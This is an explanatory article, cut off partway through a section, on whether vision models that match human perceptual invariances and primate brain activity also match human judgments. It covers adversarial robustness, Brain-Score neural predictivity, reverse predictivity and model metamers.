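# Does matching human perceptual invariances bring AI judgments closer to human ones?

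## What it means for a model to see and judge as people do

A computer vision model takes in the pixels of an image and returns an answer, such as the name of the object in it. Most current models are artificial neural networks, which are stacks of layers, each containing many simple units that combine the outputs of the layer below. In the 2010s neuroscientists found that activity inside some of these networks resembles activity in the visual areas of primate brains, and researchers have since built and trained networks to strengthen the resemblance. It is still unclear whether a network that responds to images somewhat as a brain does will also be unaffected by the changes that people ignore, make the same mistakes as people or reach the same judgments. Most of the evidence concerns image classifiers, which assign each image one label from a fixed list, usually the 1,000 categories of ImageNet,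 a large collection of labelled photographs.

### A cat moved, dimmed and repainted

When a neural network processes a photograph of a cat, each unit in a given layer has some level of activity, and the pattern of activity across the layer is that layer's representation of the photograph. A brain area has representations in the same sense, made up of its neurons' firing rates. *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012) describes each image's pattern of firing rates as a point in a space with one axis per neuron.

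If a cat in a photo moves to the left of the frame, or the light dims, nearly every pixel changes, yet a person still reports a cat. An invariance is a change to the image that leaves a system's representation or response the same, and a sensitivity is a change that alters it. The same change can be either, depending on where in the system one measures. Shifting the cat may greatly alter the responses of a network's early layers without changing its final label. Recognition needs both invariances and sensitivities, since a system invariant to everything would give every image the same label.

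Being invariant to the right things is difficult. All the views of one cat, at every position, size, angle and brightness, form a surface in the space of neural activity. At the retina, the surfaces for different objects are tangled together, which DiCarlo and colleagues compare to crumpled paper, and no flat boundary can separate cats from dogs. Later stages of vision flatten and separate the surfaces until a weighted sum of the neurons' responses is enough to tell the objects apart.

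People's answers about what an image shows are largely invariant to a change of surface and sensitive to a change of shape, while ResNet-50, a standard classifier in 2018, showed something close to the reverse. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used software to give a photographed cat the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50 labelled the original photograph "tabby cat" with 71.1% confidence and the altered one "Indian elephant" with 63.9%. The researchers made 1,280 such images, each combining the outline of one category with the surface of another, and showed them to people for 300 milliseconds each. When answers matched either the outline or the surface, people followed the outline 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 did so 22.1% of the time.

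In primates, the flattening takes place along the ventral visual stream, a series of brain areas running towards the temples. Signals travel from the retina through a relay in the thalamus to cortical areas V1, V2 and V4, and then to inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the late stage most closely tied to object recognition. Each area starts to respond about 10 milliseconds after the one before it, so much of IT is active about 100 milliseconds after light reaches the eye. By then, DiCarlo and colleagues report, a weighted sum over a few hundred IT neurons can identify an object despite moderate changes in its position and size. A typical IT neuron responds to many different objects, and the strength of its response changes as an object moves, but the ranking of objects by how strongly it responds to them tends to stay the same. The invariance is therefore more a property of the population than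 of any single neuron. Much of this evidence comes from monkeys. The matching region in people is less certain, but is probably in and around the lateral occipital cortex.

### Four things called alignment

Researchers use "alignment" for several relations between a model and people, and they can switch from one to another within an argument without anyone noticing.

One way a model can resemble people is in its internal activity. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) defines representational alignment as how far the internal representations of two systems agree. A common test is whether pairs of images that produce similar patterns in one system also do so in the other. Alignment with recorded brain activity is usually called brain alignment. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and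 Griffiths, 2023) illustrates a lack of representational alignment with the example of an alchemist and a chemist, who represent the world so differently that generalization and learning suffer.

A model shares people's invariances when it ignores the image changes that people ignore and registers the ones that people register. Behavioural alignment concerns only whether the model and people give the same answers to the same images, including the same wrong answers. A model can also agree with people in judgments that go beyond naming, such as which of two photographs is better or whether a street scene looks dangerous. This kind of agreement is close to what AI researchers call value alignment, the goal of building systems that accord with human values, which Muttenthaler and colleagues describe as notoriously hard to define and measure.

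The hypothesis examined here is that each of these four relations leads to the next. If a model's internal activity resembles the brain's, the model should discard the same information as the brain. If it does, it should give the same answers as people and fail on the same images. And if it recognises things as people do, its judgments about them should come closer to human judgments.

Similar activity in a network and a brain does not guarantee shared invariances, because researchers usually measure it on ordinary photographs, where shape and texture go together. A network that tracks fur and a brain that tracks outlines will both respond consistently to ordinary cats, and the difference may appear only when they are shown a cat with a different texture. Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that confounded features of this kind can inflate estimates of alignment.

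Shared invariances need not bring the same answers either, because an answer also depends on the readout, the last step that turns a representation into a response. Two systems could ignore the same changes of lighting and position and still disagree about which animals are wolves and which are dogs. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) writes the answer as g(f(x)), where f turns an image x into a representation and g turns that representation into behaviour. If two systems give different answers, they must differ in f, in g or in both. If they give the same answers, we can't infer anything about f. Muttenthaler and colleagues illustrate this with two sorting programs that return identical lists by different steps, and they conclude that similar representations are neither necessary nor sufficient for similar outputs.

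People who recognize the same things can still judge them differently. For example, two people can name every object in a street scene identically and disagree about whether it is safe to cross.

### Why the chain looked plausible

The early evidence was still encouraging. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) evaluated thousands of networks on 5,760 images of objects in varied positions, sizes and poses, and recorded the responses of 168 IT neurons to the same images. Networks that categorised the objects better also predicted the neural responses better, with a correlation of 0.78 among networks optimised for recognition without neural data. The researchers then built a larger network that matched human performance on the recognition tasks. Its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance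 in IT responses, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model.

As a control, that study also tested a hypothetical observer with perfect knowledge of the category labels, which predicted IT responses significantly less well than the network did. The network therefore had more in common with the brain than correct answers alone, and a natural interpretation was that the demands of recognition lead brains and machines to similar solutions. But the network left half of the explainable variance unexplained, and predicting responses to ordinary variations in pose and position does not show which other changes the two systems ignore. Researchers later turned such predictions into standing benchmarks.

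More recent work also finds that models' match to human judgments and their match to brain activity improve together. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compares nine models before and after extra training on human judgments of similarity. On average, the training raised the models' accuracy at predicting people's choices among three images from 0.480 to 0.579. It also raised the correlation between predicted and measured IT activity from 0.352 to 0.404, a modest gain. Because the training targeted human judgments, this result doesn't show whether training on brain activity would bring models' judgments closer to people's.

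Some AI safety researchers also hoped for shared representations because people might find it easier to specify their intentions to a machine whose concepts match their own.

### Adversarial perturbations and robust models

Ordinary networks conspicuously lack the human invariance to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image computed to push a model towards a wrong answer. A whole field has grown up around this problem. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a quick way to compute such changes. Training a network already involves calculating how a measure of its error, called the loss, responds to small adjustments. The same calculation, applied to the pixels, shows whether making each one slightly brighter or slightly darker would increase the loss. The method then moves every pixel by the same small amount in the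 direction that increases it. The new image is x + ε · sign(∇ₓL), where x is the original image, L is the loss, ∇ₓL is its slope with respect to each pixel, and ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, an ε of 1 was enough to change the label that GoogLeNet, a leading classifier at the time, gave to a photograph.

Such tiny changes matter because there are so many of them. A toy model could multiply each of the 150,528 numbers in a small colour image by a weight of plus or minus 0.01 and add up the results. Shifting every number by one step in the direction that raises the total would increase it by about 1,505, but shifting them in random directions would typically move it by only about 4, because most of the shifts would cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that real networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. Their experiments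 on handwritten digits fit this account. Training on perturbed examples cut a network's error on perturbed digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, whereas training with random noise of the same size left it at 86% or more.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made both the attack and the defence stronger. Their attack takes many small steps, recalculates the harmful direction after each one, and pulls back any pixel that has strayed further than epsilon from its original value. Their defence, adversarial training, is a contest between two optimisations:

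min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the network's adjustable weights, y for the correct label and δ for a perturbation within the limit. The inner step searches for the perturbation that increases the current network's error most, and the outer step adjusts the weights so that the network still gives the correct label. A robust model is a network trained in this way, so that small perturbations change its answers less.

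Robust models still make many mistakes under attack. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of such models, puts their accuracy on ImageNet at 26 to 64% under attack with an epsilon of 4, which means each pixel can change by at most 4 steps. On undisturbed images they reach 50 to 84%, still below the reference accuracy of 93.58%. Their robustness also covers only a small part of what people ignore. Moving a cat slightly to the left in a photo changes many pixels by far more than 4 steps, but people still see a cat. Mądry and colleagues chose their limit as a stand-in for perceptual similarity and named finding better stand-ins as an important direction for research. Even so, robust models are useful for testing whether matching human invariances brings AI judgments closer to human ones, because their developers deliberately gave them an invariance that people roughly have.

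### People as the ceiling

People disagree, so no model can agree with all of them. Suppose ten people look at an ambiguous animal, and seven call it a lion and three a golden retriever. A model that answers "lion" agrees with 70% of them, and no single answer can do better. Two people drawn at random from the ten agree only 53% of the time. A model's score for human-likeness therefore means little without the corresponding score for people, which depends on whether individuals are compared with each other or with the majority.

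Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They searched the output of an image generator for pictures that two robust classifiers labelled differently, each with high confidence, and kept 1,008 of them. Sixty participants then chose between the two labels, and ten people judged each picture. Participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Seventeen other robust models, which weren't used to make the pictures, agreed with the participants 67.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so these models covered a little over half the distance from guessing to human agreement. They covered only about a third of the distance to a perfect score, but that benchmark is too strict because the participants didn't always agree with each other.

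The four classifiers that Reznik and colleagues used to make the pictures matched participants' choices 48.6 to 51.3% of the time, no better than chance. Their average had to be about 50%, because each picture sets two of the four against each other on a two-way choice, so exactly one of them matches any given participant. The more informative result is that none of the four was reliably closer to people than the others. The 67.3% for the other models is better evidence that stability under small perturbations does not give a model human category boundaries. But it comes from pictures the researchers selected because robust models disagreed on them, so it is a poor guide to how often such models and people disagree over ordinary photographs.

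A ceiling is also specific to the group of people it was measured in. Reznik and colleagues recruited adults under 51 who lived in the United States and spoke English as a first language. Muttenthaler and colleagues review work on musical rhythm with 39 groups of participants in 15 countries. All the groups favoured rhythms built on simple whole-number ratios, but which rhythms they treated as distinct categories depended heavily on the local music. A model can match one population closely and another less well, so calling it "human-like" requires specifying which people it matches.

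Matching people is also different from being correct. A model that identifies a cat in a photograph too blurred for any person to recognize is correct but isn't behaving like a person. Feather and colleagues note more generally that superhuman performance reveals that a system isn't human. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite evidence that object recognition models with better performance often align worse with human judgments. Some images have no correct answer, and Geirhos and colleagues told their participants that this was true of the repainted objects. Whether a model should be correct or match people depends on its use. A program that reads medical scans should be correct, while one that predicts what a driver will notice should match the driver, including what the driver misses.

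A closer match also does not always make a model more useful. Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested how well models learn a new task from a few examples and found a U-shaped relationship, in which models very close to human representations and models very far from them both learned better than those in between.

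## How well models predict neurons, and what that says about invariances

The 48.5% that Yamins and colleagues reported for IT cortex measures neural predictivity, or how well a fitted map from a model's activity predicts recorded brain activity on new images. Several of the same researchers later built Brain-Score, a public platform that runs such measurements on any submitted model. In *Brain-Score*, Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018) started from the premise that the networks most functionally similar to the brain will contain the mechanisms most like the brain's. If that is right, a high score is a reason to expect shared invariances, though how strong a reason depends on what goes into the score.

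### From monkeys to a score

*Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2019) describes the recording procedure for areas V4 and IT. Monkeys kept their eyes on the centre of a screen while 2,560 images appeared there for 100 milliseconds each. Every image contained one object pasted at random onto a natural background. Electrodes recorded from 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT. At each site, the electrode picked up one neuron or a few neighbouring ones. For each site and image, the researchers averaged the activity between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the image appeared.

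They then ran the same images through the model and noted the activity of its units. Model units don't pair off with neurons, so the comparison needs a map from one to the other. For a single recording site, the map is

predicted response = w · f(x) + b

where f(x) is the list of unit activities that image x produces, w is a list of weights with one for each unit, and b is a constant. A linear map of this kind can only scale the model's features and add them up. The researchers fitted the weights with a method called partial least squares, which first condenses the features into a small number of combinations (here 25) that vary closely with the neural responses.

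The researchers fitted the weights on 90% of the images and used them to predict the responses to the remaining 10%. They did this ten times, holding out a different tenth each time, so that every image had a prediction from weights fitted without it. The score for a site is the correlation between its predicted and recorded responses, and the score for an area is the median over its sites. For most models, they reported the score from the layer that predicted the area best.

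Even a perfect model could not reach a correlation of 1, because a neuron responds a little differently each time the same image appears. The noise ceiling is the highest correlation a model could reach given this variability. Researchers can estimate it by showing each image many times, averaging the responses separately for each half of the showings, and correlating the two sets of averages.

Suppose a model's predictions correlate at 0.5 with the recorded responses and the ceiling is 0.8. The corrected score is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. Researchers often square this to get the share of explainable variance that the model accounts for, here 0.39. The worked example in Brain-Score's public code is consistent with the squared version, where a raw value of 0.225 and a ceiling of 0.816 yield a score of 0.076, the square of their ratio. The same model could therefore score 0.5, 0.625 or 0.39 on the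 same data, depending on which version a paper reports.

The correction works badly for unreliable neurons. *Deep Neural Networks Explain Spiking Activity in Auditory Cortex* used the same kind of correction in a study of hearing in monkeys. It found that dividing by very low ceilings can produce correlations much greater than 1, the maximum for a real correlation.

The score also depends on the type of map. *Quantifying the Brain Predictivity of Artificial Neural Networks With Nonlinear Response Mapping* replaced the linear map with a small neural network and predicted responses from 88 V4 and 168 IT sites considerably better than linear maps had. The models were ordinary image classifiers, and only the map was more powerful. One reason to prefer linear maps is that a flexible enough map can compute features that the model lacks.

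Brain-Score also combines results into an overall score, which in the 2019 version was the average of a model's scores for V4, IT, the timing of IT responses and matching people's answers. Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2020), in *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence*, weighted all benchmarks equally because any other weighting seemed arbitrary for the time being. An overall score therefore mixes neural and behavioural similarity, and only the neural parts are relevant to which image changes a representation keeps or discards.

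### What prediction implies in each direction

Suppose that a linear map predicted the brain's responses exactly, for every possible image:

r(x) = W f(x) + b

Here r(x) is the list of responses at all the recorded sites, and W is a table of weights with one row per site. If two images, x₁ and x₂, produce the same activity in the model, so that f(x₁) = f(x₂), then the right-hand side is the same for both, and r(x₁) = r(x₂). The model would therefore have no invariance that the recorded part of the brain lacks. The argument holds for any fixed function in place of W, linear or not.

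It doesn't work in reverse. The difference between the brain's responses to two images is

r(x₁) − r(x₂) = W [f(x₁) − f(x₂)]

and this can be zero even when the bracket isn't, because the weights can cancel a difference or multiply it by zero. There is a lot of room for this. If a layer has 2,048 units and the map leads to 168 sites, there are at least 1,880 independent directions in which the model's activity could change without altering a single prediction. Some of those changes might register in neurons that nobody recorded, since 168 sites are a tiny sample of IT. Others might register nowhere in the brain. A perfect forward score is compatible with both.

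A model can predict the brain's responses perfectly without sharing its invariances. Suppose a model has two features, a for an object's outline and b for its surface texture, and the brain responds only to outline, with r = 2a. A weighted sum of the features with weights (2, 0) predicts the brain's response perfectly. If a photograph of a cat has a = 3 and b = 3, and repainting the cat raises b to 8, the brain's response stays at 6. The model's activity changes from (3, 3) to (3, 8), and if its classifier relies on texture, its label changes as well.

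Reverse predictivity is how well recorded brain activity predicts the activity of a model's units. In the example, the brain's response predicts feature a perfectly, since a = r / 2, but doesn't predict b at all if texture and outline vary independently across the images. Averaged over the two features, reverse predictivity is 50%, compared with 100% in the forward direction, and the gap reveals the extra feature. If reverse prediction were exact on all images, any two images that produced the same response in the recorded brain area would also produce the same response in the model, so the model would have all of the brain area's invariances. If prediction were exact in both directions, the two systems would have the same invariances.

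This argument depends on the condition "all images". Suppose the experimenter shows only ordinary photographs, in which outline and texture go together, so that a always equals b. The weights (1, 1) then fit the brain's responses exactly as well as (2, 0). Ridge regression, a common fitting method that favours small weights, would choose (1, 1), because its squared weights sum to 2 rather than 4. For the repainted cat, this map predicts a response of 11, but the brain's response is still 6. Reverse prediction would miss the error too, because on those photographs the brain's response predicts b as well as it predicts a.

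Models are also far from predicting neural responses perfectly. If a model accounts for half of the explainable variance, there could still be many images that it treats as identical and the brain does not. Researchers can look for such images by synthesizing ones that the model treats as identical (model metamers) and showing them to people. This tests perception, which depends on how the brain reads out IT activity, rather than IT activity itself.

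### The brain predicts models poorly

*Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026) measured how well models predict neurons in macaque IT cortex and how well those neurons predict the models' units. The best models accounted for about 50% of the variance in the neurons' responses, but many units in those models could not be predicted from the neurons. According to York University's release on the published version, *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the researchers used 1,320 natural or naturalistic pictures of ten kinds of object, such as bears, chairs and faces, against indoor or outdoor scenes. They also used 300 pictures showing the same objects as outlines, drawings and other artistic variations.

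A few hundred recording sites might be too few to predict thousands of model units, whatever the model is like. To test this, Muzellec and Kar used the neurons of one monkey to predict those of another, and found that prediction worked equally well in both directions. That symmetry alone is weak evidence, because similar samples from similar brains should predict each other about equally well even if both are too small. Comparing targets is more informative, because a shortage of electrodes would have hurt predictions of both model features and another monkey's neurons. According to York University's account, IT activity fails to predict many of the models' features as well as the models predict neurons, but no such failure appears when the targets are another monkey's neurons.

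The units that the brain predicts well also seem to matter more for behaviour. Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Mapping*, recorded from 288 IT sites in two macaques and collected judgments from 80 people. Each task was a choice between two of the ten objects, and the tasks covered all 45 pairs. In each of several networks, they compared the 10% of units that IT predicted best with the 10% it predicted worst. The best-predicted units were better at predicting which images people and monkeys found hard. This fits the hypothesis that the more of the brain's features a model shares, the more it behaves like a person. But a unit could be both hard to predict from IT and uninformative about behaviour simply because it hardly responds to any of these objects.

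Making models bigger may widen the gap. Dodaro (2026), in *Neuroscience Seminars at York University*, reports from a talk by Muzellec that greater capacity and single-task training raised forward predictivity but lowered reverse predictivity, while training on several behaviourally meaningful tasks avoided the decline. The two-feature example suggests that this happens because each added feature gives the forward map another feature to use, so the forward score rarely falls, but any added feature that the brain lacks lowers the reverse score.

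Models can also lack information that the brain represents. Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues (2026) report in *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks encode object position* that IT represents an object's position in a form that matches its perceived position, while current networks do not. A model that discarded position altogether would be more invariant than IT.

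If extra features are the problem, one remedy is to train models to spread their activity over fewer of them. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (August 2026) tried something close to this in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*. They used a ResNet-50 with SimCLR, a method that trains a network without labels to produce similar outputs for two altered versions of the same photo. They then steered the shape of the network's representation at one layer.

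The shape in question is how the variation in a layer's activity divides among independent directions. If the directions are ranked from the most variable to the least, the variance along the i-th often falls off roughly as

variance ∝ i^(−α)

With a larger exponent α, variation falls off faster across directions, so a few directions carry most of it. Kostousov and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective, λ |α − α*|, where α* is the target exponent and λ sets the penalty's strength. They did not train the network on neural data, but tested it afterwards on 3,200 images and 168 IT sites, the same number of sites as in Brain-Score's IT benchmark.

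With the strongest steering, reverse predictivity rose from 12% to 29%. The harmonic mean of forward (F) and reverse (R) predictivity, 2FR / (F + R), which stays low if either is low, rose from about 20% to 31%. The paper describes the loss in forward predictivity as modest, but solving the formula with the rounded figures suggests a larger fall, from very roughly 60% to about 33%.

In the two-feature model, deleting the texture feature would raise reverse predictivity from 50% to 100% and leave forward predictivity unchanged. The fall in forward predictivity therefore suggests that the steering removed or distorted some features that the brain has, as well as some that it lacks. The network's effective dimensionality, a count of how many directions carry a substantial share of the variation, did fall as the exponent rose. The scores also kept improving past an exponent of about 1, the value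 earlier work had reported for visual cortex, so the gain did not come only from copying the brain's geometry. The experiment covers one network, one layer and one set of recordings, and did not test whether the steered network's answers became more like people's.

All of these comparisons may also depend on what the animal is doing. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* compared 38 networks with IT activity while two monkeys either passively viewed 1,320 images or actively discriminated the objects in them. The researchers had expected networks trained for object recognition to predict IT better during the active task, but alignment was lower. Scores from passive viewing may therefore overstate how well the models predict IT.

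### Models that tie, and a test that separates them

Networks with very different designs and training often predict brain activity about equally well. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well, After Training and Fitting* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2021) found this in humans, but trained networks accounted for 57% more of the explainable variance than untrained ones.

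Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, checked whether newer and more varied models would differ more in how well they predict brain activity. They compared 47 models with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) recordings from ten people who watched more than 1,000 three-second video clips. fMRI tracks changes in blood oxygen in voxels, small cubes of brain tissue that each contain a great many neurons. The models included image classifiers, video models, models that match pictures with captions and a model that reconstructs scenes in three dimensions.

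V-JEPA 2, a family of models that learn from video by filling in hidden parts, scored best overall. The caption-matching and three-dimensional models were close behind, despite differing from V-JEPA 2 in architecture, training data and purpose. The researchers counted a model as effectively tied with the best one if its average score fell within the best model's 95% confidence interval, computed by resampling the ten people. For most brain regions, several models met that standard. With only ten people, the intervals are fairly wide, so a larger study might find real differences. Even so, a score that can't distinguish a caption-matching model from a video model probably can't show which image changes each one ignores.

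*Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) distinguishes between models of similar accuracy by testing how easily their predictions can be disrupted. The study used ridge regression to predict fMRI responses from each of 14 standard networks and several robust versions of ResNet-50. The responses came from four people who had viewed the same 1,000 images, and were recorded in three brain regions that respond most strongly to faces, bodies and scenes, respectively. The networks predicted these responses with nearly the same accuracy.

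The researchers then searched for the small change to each image that would alter the predicted brain response the most. In symbols, a model's sensitivity for one voxel is

s = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of | g(f(x)) − g(f(x + δ)) |

where f is the network, g is the fitted map to the voxel and δ is the perturbation. In the main analysis, ε limited the overall size of the perturbation, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, rather than the change to any single pixel. A pilot experiment indicated that people could not detect perturbations at the limit the researchers chose.

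Such perturbations drastically changed the standard networks' predictions. In one case, a barely visible change to a picture of a face pushed the predicted response of the face region far outside its normal range, while the same noise, shuffled, had almost no effect. The robust networks' predictions were much more stable. Sensitivity to the perturbations also distinguished the models far better than accuracy did.

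This result goes beyond the derivation above, because a perfect map would discard features that the brain lacks, and even a fragile network could then yield stable predictions of brain activity. The fitted maps evidently kept some fragile features, just as the weights (1, 1) kept texture in the two-feature example. Those features helped predict brain activity on natural photographs, and the fitting procedure could not detect that they would stop varying with the other features under a perturbation.

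McNeal and Ratan Murty also tested each network's perturbations on the other networks. Those made for one standard network had little effect on the rest, which suggests that each network is fragile in its own way. If the networks had all captured a sensitivity of the human visual system, the same perturbation should have affected them all. Perturbations made for robust networks transferred somewhat better. When allowed to be larger, they also changed images in visibly meaningful ways. An image optimised to lower the predicted response of the face region lost its face-like features, and one optimised to raise the response gained them. For standard networks, a much smaller change produced the same predicted effect, but it had no recognisable pattern.

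The study's weakness is that nobody scanned people while they looked at the perturbed images. The researchers assumed that a change people can't see should hardly alter the response of a high-level visual region. That is reasonable but not certain. In a 2022 paper, Chong Guo and colleagues argued that robust networks may already be as stable as the biological representations they model, which implies that neurons are somewhat fragile too. The study establishes that models with equal scores make very different predictions about invariance, but until someone records the brain responses, we can only infer which model is right from what people notice.

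### Whether prediction explains anything

Critics mostly accept the scores and dispute what people conclude from them. In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argue that good prediction on large sets of natural images doesn't test any hypothesis about how vision works, because properties such as outline and texture vary together in those images. They propose controlled experiments in which researchers change one property at a time and compare how people and models respond, as in the test with repainted cats.

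In a related argument, the cognitive scientists Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin point out that a model could predict the brain's activity without working as the brain does, just as a street can be wet when it hasn't rained. Prediction is still evidence, because a model that worked as the brain does would predict the brain's activity, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many other explanations there are. High neural predictivity has at least two other good explanations.

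One explanation is that the world has regularities which any capable system will pick up. Conwell et al. (2024), in *Monkey See, Model Knew*, compared how well vision models, language models and models that combine the two predict brain activity in four people and six macaques. All the subjects had viewed the same 1,000 images, and each image had a caption. The pattern of results was markedly similar in the two species. Macaques don't have language, so the researchers concluded that language models can predict visual activity because language reflects the statistical structure of the visual world. A model that works only from captions is invariant to every change in an image that leaves the caption the same, including changes a monkey can notice, such as a cat moving or the light dimming. If such a model predicts activity in visual cortex at all, prediction must be possible without anything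 like the brain's invariances.

The other explanation is that a richer set of features is more likely to contain some combination that the regression can fit to the neurons. Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner found that networks whose activity spreads over more dimensions tend to predict visual cortex better. This may be because their features contain more combinations to fit, or because the cortex itself uses many dimensions. The steering experiment by Kostousov and colleagues is consistent with both readings, since cutting the number of effective dimensions lowered forward predictivity and raised reverse predictivity.

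A fitted map can also predict a brain region without the network units that respond to the same things. Some units in image networks respond mainly to faces, bodies or scenes, as some brain regions do. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity observed in artificial neural networks* fitted the map first without these units and then with only these units, and found them neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting the corresponding regions.

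Schrimpf and colleagues, who founded Brain-Score, have answered some of these criticisms. They treat each model as a hypothesis that new data can refute, and they expect every existing model to be wrong in some way. They don't require models to be simple or easy to interpret, because the brain may not be either. They also want the platform to include every benchmark that seems even distantly relevant, which would cover the controlled experiments that critics ask for. On this view, a high score for a model with the wrong invariances is a sign that the platform needs another benchmark.

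However, a benchmark built from a controlled experiment can leave out the experiment's controls. A list of recent work on Brain-Score from MIT includes an August 2026 conference paper by Marin Dujmović, one of Bowers's co-authors, and colleagues. The paper is about Gestalt processing, the way people see separate elements as a whole. Its title states that networks which do well on a Brain-Score benchmark for this "do not support human-like Gestalt processing".

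Accurate models can also be a starting point for explanation. Neuroscience News' *Mini-AI Decodes the Macaque Visual Brain* reports on a *Nature* paper by Benjamin Cowley and colleagues, who first trained large models to predict how neurons in macaque visual cortex respond to natural images. They ended up with a much smaller and simpler model, which makes it easier to see what the neurons respond to. If a small model predicts as well as a large one, most of the large one's features were unnecessary for the prediction, and researchers can examine the rest one by one.

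Others have responded by trying to make the comparison stricter. Feather and colleagues propose a NeuroAI Turing Test, which a model passes if its behaviour matches and its internal activity differs from a brain's by no more than one individual's brain differs from another's. This gives a definite standard for judging whether a score such as 50% is good, but how demanding the standard is depends on the measure. In the fMRI comparison by Höfling and colleagues, the best models already reached or exceeded the brain-to-brain level in almost every region when the measure was linear prediction, but not when it compared which pairs of clips produce similar patterns of activity. The models may have scored so well on linear prediction partly because one person's fMRI data are noisy, which makes a single brain a poor predictor of another. When Höfling and colleagues averaged the other nine people's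 data before predicting the tenth person's, the brain-to-brain level rose substantially.

*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani et al., 2025) looks for the strictest class of maps that still links one animal's neural responses to another's, then applies that class from model to brain and from brain to model. The strictest option would be to pair each model unit with a single neuron, but that test would be useless for judging models if two animals of the same species failed it. A stricter map is less able to ignore the model's surplus features or to assemble the brain's features out of unrelated parts, so a good score under such a map would be better evidence of shared invariances, although only for the kinds of images in the experiment.

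Höfling and colleagues also require a model to reproduce how brain regions relate to each other. V1 resembles V2 more than it resembles a face region, and each region has its own profile of similarity to all the others. These profiles were highly consistent from one person to the next. A model layer that resembles V1 should therefore share V1's profile, including a poor match to regions unlike V1. The models that had tied for first place scored very differently on this test, and the V-JEPA 2 models, which led the ordinary ranking, did badly for most regions. In the main analysis, every model's profile matched the human ones less closely than one person's matched another's.

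## Images that a model treats as identical, shown to people

Some researchers search directly for image changes that barely affect a model's activity, because a prediction score can't identify them. They synthesize an image, called a model metamer, that produces nearly the same activity in a model layer as a natural photograph does, and then ask people what it shows. The term comes from the study of colour, where metamers are physically different lights that look the same because they excite the eye's receptors equally. *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (Feather, Durango and colleagues, 2019) reported the first version of this test and found that people recognized metamers from a network's early layers better than those from its late layers. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather,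 Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) extended the test to dozens of models of vision and hearing, with nearly 400 participants.

### Making a metamer

The search starts from an image of random noise. A program runs the noise and a photograph, say of a cat, through the network and measures how far apart their activities are at one chosen layer:

distance = ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

A is the list of activities that the photograph produces, A′ is the list for the synthesized image, and the bars stand for the length of a list, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The program then calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the distance, and shifts all the pixels slightly to reduce it. This is gradient descent, which is also used to train networks, but here the pixels change while the network's weights stay fixed. Feather and colleagues took 24,000 such steps for each image.

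A toy model with two pixels shows why the result can look nothing like a cat. Suppose a layer has one unit, which adds the pixels together. The photograph is (3, 1), so the unit's activity is 4. The noise is (0.5, 0.1), which gives an activity of 0.6. Gradient descent raises both pixels equally, because each contributes equally to the sum, and stops at (2.2, 1.8), where the activity is also 4. The pixels still differ by 0.4, as they did in the noise, rather than by 2, as in the photograph, because gradient descent changes only what affects the unit's activity, and that depends on the sum alone.

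The search never matches the activity exactly, and a poor match would make the test meaningless, so the researchers kept an image only if the activity it produced was closer to the photograph's, on each of three measures, than they would expect from a million random pairs of training images. The network also had to give both images the same label. Most of these networks pass signals in one direction only, so a match at one layer carries forward to every later layer. Earlier layers can still respond quite differently to the two images.

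If people can't recognize the cat in an image that passes these checks, the layer must have discarded information that people use to recognize cats, and no later layer can recover it. The model has an invariance that people lack, and the experimenter didn't have to guess what it was in advance.

Passing the test means much less than failing it. A model that only copied its input would pass, because the only metamer of a photograph would be the photograph itself, which people would recognize, but the model could not recognize anything. The test also does not detect the opposite mismatch, in which people ignore a change that the model responds to.

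Participants only had to name the object, not judge whether the metamer looked identical to the photograph. People can tell two pictures of the same cat apart by the background or the lighting, but a network trained only to name objects doesn't need to preserve those details. Naming is therefore a fairer test of such a network, and an image that people can't name would also fail the stricter test of looking identical to the photograph.

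### Near chance at the last layers

For the vision experiments, Feather and colleagues took 400 ImageNet photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as bear, chair and truck. Each image appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise and then 16 icons to choose from. Each participant saw only one version of each photograph, either the original or a metamer from one layer of one model, so nobody could identify a metamer by remembering the original. They ran 12 such experiments on 270 people. In an earlier laboratory version of the task, people named about 89% of natural photographs correctly, and the online participants did at least as well.

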